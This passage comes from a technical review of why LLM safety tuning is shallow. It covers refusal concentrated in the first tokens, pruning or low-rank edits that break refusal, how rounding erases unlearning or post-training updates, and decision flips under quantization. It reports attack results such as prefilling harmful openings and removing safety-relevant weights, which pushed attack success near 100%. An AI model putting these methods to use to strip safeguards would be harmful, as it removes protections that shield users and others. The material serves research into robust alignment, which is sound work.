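and pushing the first factor towards zero makes the whole answer improbable even if the second factor stays at 1.

Ordinary training does little to lower the second factor. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half of a harmful answer. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so the reward model rarely penalizes what follows one.

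Different training data can extend the effect of safety tuning further into a response. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 57.0% of cases. The rate fell to 4.5% after they trained the model further on ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, many of which began with a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from changing how DPO presents its training pairs. Averaged over three models, suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale.

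A model can still represent whether its reply is harmful even when safety tuning has only a shallow effect on the output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and examines the activations there. The further the reply has gone, the more clearly those activations separate harmful content from harmless.

### Few weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat for weights that matter to refusal but not to general ability. Their main score for a weight w is |w · ∂L/∂w|, which estimates how much the loss L would change if w became zero. They calculated it once with L measuring how well the model predicts its refusals of harmful requests, and once with L measuring how well it predicts ordinary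 replies. They then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary replies.

Setting fewer than 3% of the 7B model's weights to zero in this way brought the attack success rate close to 100%, while average accuracy on six benchmarks stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the benchmarks have two options per question and three have four. A model could therefore lose nearly 40% of its advantage over guessing and still score above 0.5. The attack success rate counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, which can include nonsense.

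A second experiment is more convincing. A weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces called ranks, each of which affects one direction in the output. Wei and colleagues removed the six ranks most relevant to safety from each matrix, after subtracting their overlap with the 96 ranks most important for general ability. The attack success rate rose to 71%, while accuracy was still 0.58.

Removing the top-scoring safety weights without the subtraction reduced accuracy to about 0.35, roughly what guessing would give, because many of the weights that refusal depends on also support ordinary language use.

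Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, dispute that such methods locate a stable safety region. They repeated the search with ten different sets of harmful requests and measured the overlap by dividing the number of weights found in all ten searches by the number found in at least one. For the gradient-based score, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.46 across four models. For a related score, it was between 0.55 and 0.72. Excluding the weights that matter for general ability lowered the overlap, in one case from 0.29 to 0.18. They also could not reproduce an earlier claim that safety depends on a particular block of layers.

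This test is strict because a weight missing from even one of the ten lists does not count as shared. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have practically nothing in common, so an overlap of 0.29 suggests that some weights matter consistently. Part of the overlap may come from large weights, though, because the score multiplies by w, so large weights tend to rank high for any prompts. The 3% that Wei and colleagues found is best understood as one set of weights whose removal breaks refusal, but changes to other weights can break it too. When they froze the 48% of weights they ranked as most important for safety, training on 50 ordinary examples still raised the attack success rate to 91%.

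### Small changes to the weights

The post-training delta can be small in size, or it can leave many weights exactly as they were. A standard measure of its size is

‖W_after − W_before‖ / ‖W_before‖,

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In controlled runs that *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) describes, supervised training changed the weights by 0.6% after 600 steps and 1.7% after 10,000. A DPO run of 10,000 steps reached 1.1%. These percentages grow with the length of training and depend on the learning rate, so there is no typical value for post-training in general.

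In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference tuning, including DPO, and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed. Supervised training left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Nearly every layer and matrix had a similar share of the changed weights.

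Much of this sparsity comes from the number format. The models were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a weight w stored in this format stays the same if the change is smaller than roughly |w|/256. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changed, and reinforcement learning usually takes very small steps. Training software often keeps a 32-bit master copy in which those steps add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measures both copies during training of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Fewer than 1% of the 16-bit weights changed from one synchronization to the next, and the sparsity appeared only when the 32-bit weights were converted to 16 bits.

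Mukherjee and colleagues also treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This tolerance misses some changes that bfloat16 can represent in weights below about 0.002. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a tolerance that adjusts to the size of each weight and obtains a wider range for reinforcement learning. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) keeps its weights at 32 bits, and almost none stay the same.

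| Source | Training | Precision | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Supervised | 16-bit | 6–15% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Reinforcement learning and preference tuning | 16-bit | 68.5–96.0% |
| *The Path Not Taken* | Supervised | 16-bit | 0.6–18.8% |
| *The Path Not Taken* | Reinforcement learning | 16-bit | 36–92% |
| *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* | Supervised and DPO | 32-bit | at most 0.001% |

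It would therefore be a mistake to picture safety tuning as a few edited weights in an otherwise untouched base model. Most of the reinforcement-learning figures compare a model with its supervised predecessor, and supervised training had already changed most of the weights. Many of the runs also taught maths or general helpfulness, so the figures don't say how much of the change has to do with refusal. (Whether 4-bit rounding would erase such small changes is a separate question.)

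### Why one kind of narrowness does not imply another

Suppose post-training adds the same pattern to every row of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with only the sign differing between rows. The change is ΔW = uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors whose entries are all 1/64 or −1/64. Each of the 16.8 million weights changes, but only by 1/4096, or about 0.00024. If the original weights have a typical size of 0.02, the relative change is 1.2%, similar to the measured values above.

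The update changes the output by ΔWx = u(v·x), which always lies along u. When x points along v, this change is as long as x, while the original output Wx would typically be about 1.28 times as long as x. On that input, a 1.2% change in the weights shifts the output by more than three-quarters of its length, because millions of tiny changes add up in the same direction. For an input perpendicular to v, the output doesn't change. This invented update is small and uses one direction, but it changes every weight.

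Conversely, changing only the diagonal of the same matrix affects 0.024% of the weights but can alter the output in all 4,096 directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found updates closer to this pattern, which left most weights unchanged but had, on average, more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Rank also counts directions in which the change is minute, so an update with nearly full rank can still get most of its benefit from one direction. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a finding that a rank-one approximation of a reinforcement-learning update keeps most of the update's benefit.

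Refusal may also rely on weights that safety tuning didn't change. It depends on the model's ability to interpret a request, which mostly develops before safety tuning begins. Setting a weight involved in that ability to zero could stop refusals even if safety tuning never changed that weight.

The number of reply tokens that safety tuning affects is separate from the number of weights or directions it involves inside the model. A change confined to the first word of a reply could still involve every weight and many directions. Pan and colleagues recorded activations only at the first generated token, so their count of directions does not cover later tokens.

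### What these studies can show about RLHF

Few of these results isolate the effect of RLHF, because developers usually combine it with supervised training. Llama-2-chat, the main model in the work on tokens and on weights, was trained with both. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models, of which they class seven as aligned by preference optimization and six by fine-tuning. All 13 had a refusal direction, so the direction is evidently not specific to one training method.

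Pan and colleagues compared methods on the same starting model, though that model had already been through Meta's post-training. In the final layer, the change from supervised examples had one main direction, while the number of main directions for DPO was still rising. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) finds that DPO made a much smaller but higher-rank update than supervised training. However, its DPO run also used a learning rate ten times lower and far less data.

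### Why a narrow structure can still be robust

Refusal can depend on a single direction in activation space and still have a strong signal. Suppose rounding adds independent noise of equal variance to every coordinate of an activation vector. The noise along any one direction then has that same variance, however many directions refusal uses. The effect of rounding depends on how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the direction, relative to the noise. If they are 20 noise standard deviations apart, with the boundary halfway between, rounding will almost never move a typical prompt across it.

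Xu and colleagues, who quantized only the KV cache, express a similar idea with the ratio

α = (energy per dimension in the safety directions) / (average energy per dimension),

where energy means squared length. Under their assumptions, the signal-to-noise ratio in the safety directions is α times the ratio for the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a single direction with 1% of the energy has α = 41 and is much better protected than average. With 0.001% of the energy, α is 0.04 and the direction is very exposed. Xu and colleagues say that a value between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain the losses they saw, but they state this as a condition: refusal directions would need to carry far less energy than average as well as being few. (Energy is also an imperfect measure of signal, since it includes any part of the activation that is the same for every prompt.)

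The tested models varied widely in how much rounding their refusal behavior could withstand. Refusal collapsed at 6 bits in Qwen-2.5-7B, but in Gemma-2-9B it survived at 3 bits and failed only at 2. If refusal depends on only a few directions in both models, narrowness alone cannot explain such a large difference.

Even if safety depends on a few tokens or weights, rounding won't necessarily damage it. When a model opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time, most of its safety depends on that early choice, but a small error may leave the choice unchanged. Wei and colleagues broke refusal by removing weights chosen for that purpose, whereas a quantizer rounds all the weights. When they removed weights at random instead, safety declined noticeably, but accuracy also fell, to below 0.5 by the time 10% of the weights were gone. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the layers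 that score highest on a measure like Wei and colleagues' with the layers where noise or quantization damages safety most. The two patterns differed, so knowing which weights refusal depends on is a poor guide to where rounding will damage it.

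## Can rounding erase the small weight changes made by post-training?

Post-training often changes a weight by less than one quantization step. The erasure argument is that rounding can then undo the change, because the old and new weights round to the same number. If this happened to most of the weights, a quantized chat model would be nearly the same as a quantized base model. It would lose its safety tuning but keep what it had learned before post-training.

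A bin is a one-step-wide range of weights that round to the same value. With a 4-bit step of 0.1, weights from 0.25 to 0.35 round to 0.3, so if post-training raises a weight from 0.32 to 0.33, rounding erases the change. With an 8-bit step of 0.00625, the change remains because the two weights round to different values, 0.31875 and 0.33125.

### Unlearned text can come back

The first strong evidence for this argument came from unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget particular texts, such as private or copyrighted ones. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They applied two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text like the rejected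 reply in DPO.

Used alone, either method also destroys knowledge the model is supposed to keep. Most practical versions therefore add a constraint, either by also training on the material to keep or by penalizing changes in the model's behavior on it with a KL term. They also use small learning rates, typically 0.00001 or less, compared with a peak of 0.0003 in the training of Llama 3 8B. The constraint and the small learning rate both keep the weights close to where they started.

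With the constrained methods, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The scores below measure how closely each model's continuation of a Harry Potter passage matches the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
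| Gradient ascent, further training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, further training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Quantizing to 8 bits left the forgetting almost intact, but at 4 bits, three of the four models recovered most of the text. Calibration made little difference. After gradient ascent with the KL penalty, a score for knowledge of the forgotten news articles rose from 27.1 to 50.9 under plain rounding, and to 49.8 and 49.3 under the calibrated methods AWQ and GPTQ.

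Quantization also restored knowledge that unlearning had damaged by accident. In the same news experiment, the score for material the model was supposed to keep rose from 23.1 to 45.8, close to the quantized original model's 48.2. A return to the original weights would explain this increase, since ordinary rounding damage would be unlikely to double a knowledge score.

If rounding erases updates because they are small, larger ones should survive. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to between 0.00005 and 0.0002 and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. For gradient ascent with the KL penalty, the Harry Potter score was 16.6 in full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. But the larger updates could do a lot of damage. With gradient ascent and further training, the model scored 35.1 on a truthfulness test under the original method and 0.2 under the new one.

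In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation for the same failure. They argue that unlearning works only within a narrow region around the trained weights, so any disturbance can undo it. When they moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions, the loss for forgetting changed much more steeply than the loss for retained knowledge. On this view, rounding could undo unlearning just by disturbing the weights, much as random noise could, even if it doesn't cancel the update.

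The remedies don't show which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues exposed the most sensitive weights to simulated rounding during unlearning and updated only the layers most important for forgetting. In the news experiment with gradient ascent and the KL penalty, this cut the 4-bit score for forgotten knowledge from 50.9 to 33.0. Zhang and colleagues' method, which makes larger updates, cut it to 34.6. The recovery of retained knowledge doesn't show which explanation is right either, since noise that disrupts overly broad suppression could release both the knowledge meant to be kept and the knowledge meant to be forgotten.

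Quantization doesn't always reverse unlearning. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports four scores for how much text is still remembered after unlearning with its own method. With 4-bit quantization, two of the scores rose by less than 10 points and the other two fell.

### Almost identical weights can behave differently

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how many weights fall in the same bin before and after unlearning. They tested Llama 2 7B on the news articles, using gradient ascent along with further training on the material to keep. The average weight changed by about 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change at all.

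| Precision | Step size, one scale for the whole model | Weights in the same bin, one scale for the whole model | Weights in the same bin, one scale per tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.0000653 | 87.19% | 83.44% |
| 8-bit | 0.0167 | 99.19% | 99.00% |
| 4-bit | 0.268 | 100.00% | 99.94% |

Erasure does not easily explain the 8-bit row, although the 4-bit row appears to confirm it directly. About 99% of the weights were the same after 8-bit rounding, yet Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning survived at 8 bits. Unless the two experiments differ in some important way, the remaining 1% or so must have been enough to preserve most of the effect. The share of weights that return to their old bins is therefore a poor guide to how much of the training is lost.

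The scales in this analysis are also coarser than those in most usable 4-bit builds. *QuRL* (Li, Elangovan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for speeding up reinforcement learning, puts typical weights between 0.001 and 0.1. With a step of 0.268, nearly all of these would land in the one or two bins nearest zero, which would ruin the model with or without unlearning. If 64 weights shared a scale and the largest was 0.05, the 4-bit step would be only 0.00625. Mishra and Mehreen tested behavior on builds made with ordinary quantization software, so the overlap figures don't describe those builds.

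The proposed remedy penalizes the model during unlearning if its output scores on the unwanted text stay within 0.5 of the original scores. But many tiny weight changes can together change the outputs without any weight crossing a bin edge. On the news articles, the 4-bit model scored 24.4 for verbatim recall without the penalty and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, depending on the settings. The quantized original model scored 36.2. These numbers give little support to the claim that the penalty protects forgetting at 4 bits.

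Other remedies try to move the weights further. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates unlearning in a few layers and finds that more of the changed weights, as a share, then land in a different 4-bit bin. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also attributes the problem to small updates spread across the whole model, and uses low-rank updates instead.

### A conversational style lost in FP8

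In *DAQ* (Delta-Aware Quantization), Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the argument to ordinary post-training. They trained DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, on a small set of dialogues in a distinctive style, then quantized it to FP8. Two scores, each from 0 to 2, measured the new style and general abilities such as giving accurate answers.

| Model | How the scales were chosen | Style | General |
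|---|---|---|---|
| Before style training, 16-bit | – | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| After style training, 16-bit | – | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| FP8, one scale per block | Largest weight | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| FP8, one scale per block | Squared error | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| FP8, one scale per block | Sign of the update | 1.718 | 1.380 |
| FP8, one scale per channel | Largest weight | 1.323 | 1.501 |
| FP8, one scale per channel | Squared error | 0.440 | 1.493 |
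| FP8, one scale per channel | Sign of the update | 1.761 | 1.438 |

(For the last two methods, Yu and colleagues searched three ranges of scales. The table gives the lowest style score for squared error and the highest for the sign method.)

Standard FP8 with block scales removed about 42% of the style that training had added, while the general score held steady. We would expect this pattern if rounding erased the changes made by post-training. But the steady score is weak evidence that rounding spared other abilities, because the model scored slightly higher before the style training than after it, so even a complete return to the base model would not have lowered the score.

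More surprisingly, when Yu and colleagues searched for the scales that minimized the squared error between the quantized and post-trained weights, the numerical match improved but the behavior got much worse. The style score fell to 0.260, almost as low as the base model's.

Squared error takes no account of the base model. Write W₀ for the base weights, W for the post-trained weights and Q(W) for the quantized ones. The original update is W − W₀, and the update that remains after quantization is Q(W) − W₀. The squared difference between the two is

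‖(Q(W) − W₀) − (W − W₀)‖² = ‖Q(W) − W‖².

The base weights W₀ cancel out of the error, so the scales that minimize it don't depend on them. Suppose training raised a weight from 5.0 to 5.3. Storing it as 5.0 erases the update and storing it as 5.6 doubles it, but both give the same squared error, 0.09.

The standard quantization formula ignores the base model, so it doesn't by itself create a bias towards that model, although Yu and colleagues describe standard quantization as biased in that way. For example, if post-training raised a weight from 5.4 to 5.6 and the quantizer rounded to whole numbers, the result would be 6, which is further from the base value than 5.6 is.

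To address this, Yu and colleagues choose scales by comparing the original weight update with the one that remains after rounding. Their sign method preserves the sign of as many individual weight changes as possible, and their cosine method maximizes the cosine similarity between the two updates. The sign method fully restored the style score, while the cosine method brought it to 1.647 with block scales and 1.726 with channel scales. The sign method did so despite having a larger rounding error, which is good evidence that the total size of the error was not what mattered for style. Yu and colleagues note that they tested only one model, one number format and a few measures of behavior.

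### Small changes can survive on average

How far a weight must move to change its rounded value depends on where it sits in its bin. People who argue that rounding erases small changes usually treat half a step as the threshold, which is correct only for a weight in the middle of its bin. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the largest weight is 200, so the 4-bit step is 25, and state that only changes above 12.5 affect the quantized model. But a weight at 12.4 needs to move by only 0.1 to cross into the next bin.

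We can estimate how much this matters with a calculation for one idealized layer, separate from any of the experiments above. Suppose a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in its bin, and training raises it by δ, which is less than Δ. The weight crosses the upper edge only if it started within δ of that edge, which has probability δ/Δ. If it crosses, its rounded value rises by the whole step Δ, and otherwise the rounded value stays the same. The average change is

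Δ · (δ/Δ) = δ,

and the variance is

Δ² · (δ/Δ) − δ² = δ(Δ − δ).

Rounding erases the update in most weights and exaggerates it in the rest, and the two effects balance on average.

Suppose one output depends on 4,096 weights, every input activation is 1, and every update has the same sign. Let Δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, so each update is a hundredth of a step. Before rounding, training raises the output by 4,096 × 0.0001 = 0.41. After rounding, about 41 weights have moved by 0.01 each, which also gives 0.41, with a standard deviation of √(4,096 × 0.0001 × 0.0099), or about 0.064. The output keeps nearly all of its trained change even though 99% of the weights round to the same values as before training.

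Rounding all 4,096 weights also adds error that would be there even without post-training. Its standard deviation is 0.01 × √(4,096/12), or about 0.18. The trained change of 0.41 is still more than twice as large.

Training tends to produce weight changes that push an output in the same direction. For a single token, a step of plain gradient descent changes a weight matrix by −ηgxᵀ, where η is the learning rate, x is the input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. The output for that same input then changes by −ηg(x·x). Since x·x is a sum of squares, the weight changes in each row all push that row's output in the same direction. Real optimizers rescale the updates, and real prompts only resemble the training examples, so the agreement is usually partial.

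The calculation also suggests another explanation for why unlearning fails at 4 bits but survives at 8. Rounding noise could mask an update that rounding preserves on average. With the average change of 0.00003 from QUAIL and a 4-bit step of 0.00625, even a perfectly coherent update to 4,096 weights shifts the output by only 0.12, which is about the standard deviation of ordinary rounding noise. At 8 bits the noise is 16 times smaller. It is less clear that noise would return so many scores to those of the quantized original, as happened with the news articles.

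In *QuRL*, Li and colleagues found a related problem during reinforcement learning. They quantized the model to 8 bits again after each training step to generate practice answers faster. A step typically changed a weight by between 0.0000001 and 0.000001, and rounding erased nearly all of these changes from one step to the next in the quantized model. But the full-precision weights kept accumulating them, so this result is weak evidence about whether quantizing a finished model would erase the total change.

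### When rounding does remove an update

An update is more vulnerable to rounding if the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel. If the 4,096 changes of 0.0001 have random signs, they typically shift the output by only 64 × 0.0001 = 0.0064. The extra noise from weights crossing bin edges is still 0.064, ten times as large. For the trained shift to equal that noise, about 58% of the changes must push the output one way and 42% the other. For it to equal the ordinary rounding noise of 0.18, the split must be about 73% to 27%.

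The average is also lost if the base weights already lie on the quantizer's grid, the set of values it can represent. Each weight then starts in the middle of its bin, so an update of less than half a step cannot move it to another bin. In the example with 4,096 weights, none would change bins, and rounding would erase the whole trained shift of 0.41.

This may have inflated the loss of style in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek released the model in FP8, and Yu and colleagues converted it to 16 bits before training it. Neighboring values in their FP8 format differ by roughly 6% to 12% over most of its range. If the new scales matched the released ones, an update would have to change a weight by at least 3% to 6% to survive rounding. The post-training changes measured in other models are usually nearer 1%.

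Squared error may also have done poorly because the base model's weights were already on the grid. The post-trained weights were still close to the released FP8 values, so minimizing the error would tend to select scales that fit those values, and rounding would then restore the base weights. If the base model had been released in 16 bits, no scale would fit its weights so well, and reducing the squared error would not have this side effect.

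This probably isn't the whole explanation. The squared-error search also lowered the style score to 0.440 with one scale per channel, and a single channel scale doesn't necessarily line up with the scales DeepSeek used. The cosine similarity between the original and remaining updates was 0.235 for the build that scored 0.260 on style, so rounding had not returned every weight to its base value. Repeating the experiment on a model released in 16 bits would show how much of the loss depends on the released format.

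### The nearest tests on refusal

The unlearning experiments measured remembered text, and Yu and colleagues measured conversational style, so neither shows that rounding erases refusal. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) nevertheless cites the return of unlearned information as evidence that standard quantization damages safety tuning. But unlearning methods are designed to keep weight updates small, whereas safety tuning is often part of much longer post-training. A change of 0.00003 to a weight of 0.02 is only 0.15%, several times smaller than the relative changes measured after long supervised training.

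The closest experiment, described in NVIDIA's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025), deals with unnecessary refusals. NVIDIA converted gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model released in the 4-bit MXFP4 format, to 16 bits and trained it on FalseReject, a collection of safe prompts that models tend to refuse. In a separate test, NVIDIA trained the model to reason in languages other than English.

| Version of gpt-oss-20b | Safe prompts passed | Multilingual reasoning passed |
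|---|---|---|
| Original, MXFP4 | 30% | 16% |
| After training, 16-bit | 98% | 99% |
| Rounded back to MXFP4 | 59% | 89% |
| Trained with simulated rounding, MXFP4 | 97% | 100% |

Rounding the model back to MXFP4 removed 39 of the 68 points gained on safe prompts, but only 10 of the 83 gained on multilingual reasoning. Rounding can evidently undo more of a trained change in refusal than of another trained skill. The result for quantization-aware training shows that the 4-bit format itself can represent the new behavior.

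The conditions in this experiment were nearly ideal for erasure. The original weights were already on the MXFP4 grid, and small updates leave most blocks' power-of-two scales unchanged. In those blocks, rounding can return a weight exactly to its old value, erasing the whole update. Most chat models start from 16-bit weights, so the risk is probably lower for them. The experiment also tested the opposite kind of safety failure, since losing the update made the model refuse more.

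*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* found that rounding changed responses to harmful requests in opposite directions in two small models. When a harmful reply had already begun, Qwen2.5-3B continued it in 24.2% of cases after 4-bit rounding, up from 18.0%. But Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 34.8% of jailbreak requests after rounding, down from 45.0%, and also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. If rounding had mainly erased safety tuning and returned the models towards their base versions, we would expect both to become more compliant.

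The study did not measure how much of either model's post-training weight changes survived rounding, so erasure could still have contributed to the change in Qwen2.5-3B. A more direct test would start with a safety-tuned model whose base weights were released in 16 bits. Researchers could measure how post-training changes each layer's output on harmful prompts, before and after rounding. They could then check whether these changes shrink most on the prompts the quantized model stops refusing, and whether its new answers resemble the base model's.

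## Why can decisions change while average quality stays the same?

Rounding could weaken refusal without erasing anything the model learned from safety tuning. It changes all of the model's internal scores a little, and a small change is enough to reverse a close decision. If some refusals are close decisions, a quantized model can lose them while its average quality hardly changes.

### The chance that a decision flips

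Before a language model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Suppose that whether the model refuses or answers depends only on whether its first word is "Sorry" or "Sure". The margin m is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the model gives "Sorry" 95% and "Sure" 5%, the margin is ln(95/5), or about 2.9. If it gives them 55% and 45%, the margin is only about 0.2.

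Quantization changes the margin from m to m + ε. Many small rounding errors contribute to ε, so it should roughly follow a normal distribution, with mean zero and some standard deviation σ. The decision flips if ε is large enough, and in the right direction, to change the sign of the margin. The probability of a flip is

Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

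A refusal with a margin of 3σ flips with probability 0.13%. Removing one bit doubles the step size, which roughly doubles σ. The same margin is then only 1.5 times the new σ, and the probability of a flip rises to 6.7%. Removing two bits raises it to 22.7%.

The effect on a whole set of prompts depends on how their margins vary. The table compares two sets with the same average margin. In the first, every prompt has a margin of 3σ at 4 bits, and in the second, the margins range evenly from 0 to 6σ.

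| Bits | Flips, equal margins | Flips, spread-out margins |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 22.7% | 24.6% |

When all the margins are equal, flips are almost absent at 4 bits and rise fifty-fold at 3 bits, whereas when the margins are spread out, flips roughly double with each lost bit from the start. A steady increase in noise could therefore cause a sudden collapse in refusal like the ones Xu and colleagues saw when they quantized the KV cache. They use the same formula and argue that refusal margins vary little when a single layer determines safety. For a given margin, the chance of a flip rises from 5% to 25% when the noise grows 2.5-fold, which is about the effect of losing a little over one bit.

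The probability given by the formula never exceeds one half, however large σ becomes, so noise with a mean of zero cannot reverse more than half of a model's refusals. The three largest falls that Kadadekar found, of 55 to 68 percentage points, must therefore involve something else, perhaps the breakdown in writing that the quality score missed.

### Why perplexity hardly moves

Suppose rounding changes the probabilities for the first token of a response from 55% "Sorry" and 45% "Sure" to 48% and 52%. A model that always picks the most probable token now answers instead of refusing. But the log-probability of "Sorry" falls by only 0.136. If "Sorry" is the first token of a 100-token reference text and the other 99 tokens are as probable as before, perplexity rises by 0.14%.

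*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) gives a more general reason. If a disturbance shifts every logit by an amount proportional to a small number s, the margins and the number of flips also change in proportion to s. The KL divergence between the original and quantized predictions, however, grows with s². On text sampled from the original model, this divergence equals the expected rise in log loss, the quantity behind perplexity. Shrinking the disturbance tenfold therefore cuts the average rise in loss about a hundredfold but the number of flips only about tenfold.

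Felicio tested this on 802 altered copies of 19 open models. Some copies were quantized, while others had weights or layers removed or random noise added. For each copy, Felicio measured the flip rate, which is how often the most probable next token changed given the same preceding text. For KL divergences between 0.001 and 0.05, the flip rate was close to κ√KL, where κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. A divergence of 0.01 would raise perplexity by about 1% on text of this kind and change between 1.3% and 5.7% of the next-token choices.

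Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, was a better guide to flips. The flip rate was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of copies. But the texts were maths problems, exam questions and encyclopedia articles, so these figures show how common flips are in ordinary text, not how often refusals change.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* found that log loss poorly predicted changes in refusal. Rounding to 4 bits raised log loss on harmless replies by 0.038 per token in Llama-3.2-3B and by 0.138 in Qwen3-4B. Only Llama, which had the smaller increase, changed significantly in how often it fulfilled jailbreak requests.

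### How one token redirects a reply

A model generates each token from the ones before it, so one changed token alters the input for every later token. Most changes are harmless, such as "big" instead of "large". But much of safety tuning acts on the first few tokens of a reply, where a change can turn a refusal into an answer.

Decisions can change while average quality stays nearly the same even with very mild quantization. The study of 4-bit noise also tested 8-bit builds of its three small chat models. Each build was given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and continued from there. Average log loss on harmless text changed by at most 0.002 per token. Yet only 7% to 35% of the replies matched the 16-bit model's token for token, and the judge's verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed for 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts.

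These changes went in both directions, and the net change in the rate of harmful replies was between −1.2 and +0.7 points, with every interval including zero. Running the 16-bit model a second time on 100 prompts reproduced its text exactly, so the runtime did not cause the changes. The proposed explanation is that many replies were already near the boundary between complying and refusing, and a small disturbance changed an early token. Supplying a compliant opening probably makes such close decisions more common than in normal use.

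### When gains and losses cancel

The idea of counting flips in compressed language models comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues counted the multiple-choice answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. The two numbers were roughly equal, so accuracy hardly changed.

Dutta and colleagues use margins to explain why these changes can cancel out. Models tend to have wider margins on the questions they get right, so those answers change less often, but there are usually more of them. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and then loses 4% of those answers, which is 24. If 6% of its 400 wrong answers become right, it gains 24 and its accuracy stays at 60%.

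Average accuracy can stay almost the same when quantization corrects about as many decisions as it makes wrong. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized reward models, the networks that score replies for RLHF, and tested whether each model gave the better of two replies the higher score in 2,985 pairs. Quantizing a one-billion-parameter Llama reward model to a 4-bit format called NF4 changed 119 decisions, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%.

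A test of refusal often has too few decisions on one side for the changes to cancel out. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers 50. With the same rates as in the accuracy example, 4% of the refusals become answers and 6% of the answers become refusals. The model loses 38 refusals and gains 3, so its refusal rate falls by 3.5 points. An audit would show that accuracy held and refusal fell, even though quantization reversed refusals and correct answers at the same rate in this invented example.

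The reward models show a similar effect of starting rates. Among pairs with margins under 2σ, wrong decisions were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to flip as right ones. But 68% to 84% of these decisions had been right before quantization, so in most models more decisions flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Nobody appears to have checked how much of the reported loss of refusal comes from this imbalance. The imbalance cannot explain a difference between two builds of the same model on the same prompts, such as Kadadekar's AWQ and Q4_K_M builds.

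### Flips that quantization doesn't cause

Comparing a quantized model with the original often means changing the software too. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured the effects of quantization and of the software change separately. They used two Cloudflare models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, that choose one option from a fixed list, and compared the choices on 2,400 questions.

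| Change | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|
| Restarting the server | 0–0.92% |
| Different software, same 16-bit weights | 0.25–0.67% |
| Larger batch | 0.33–0.62% |
| Different routine for one type of layer | 0.42–0.58% |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.88–2.12% |
| 4-bit quantization | 3.50–5.79% |

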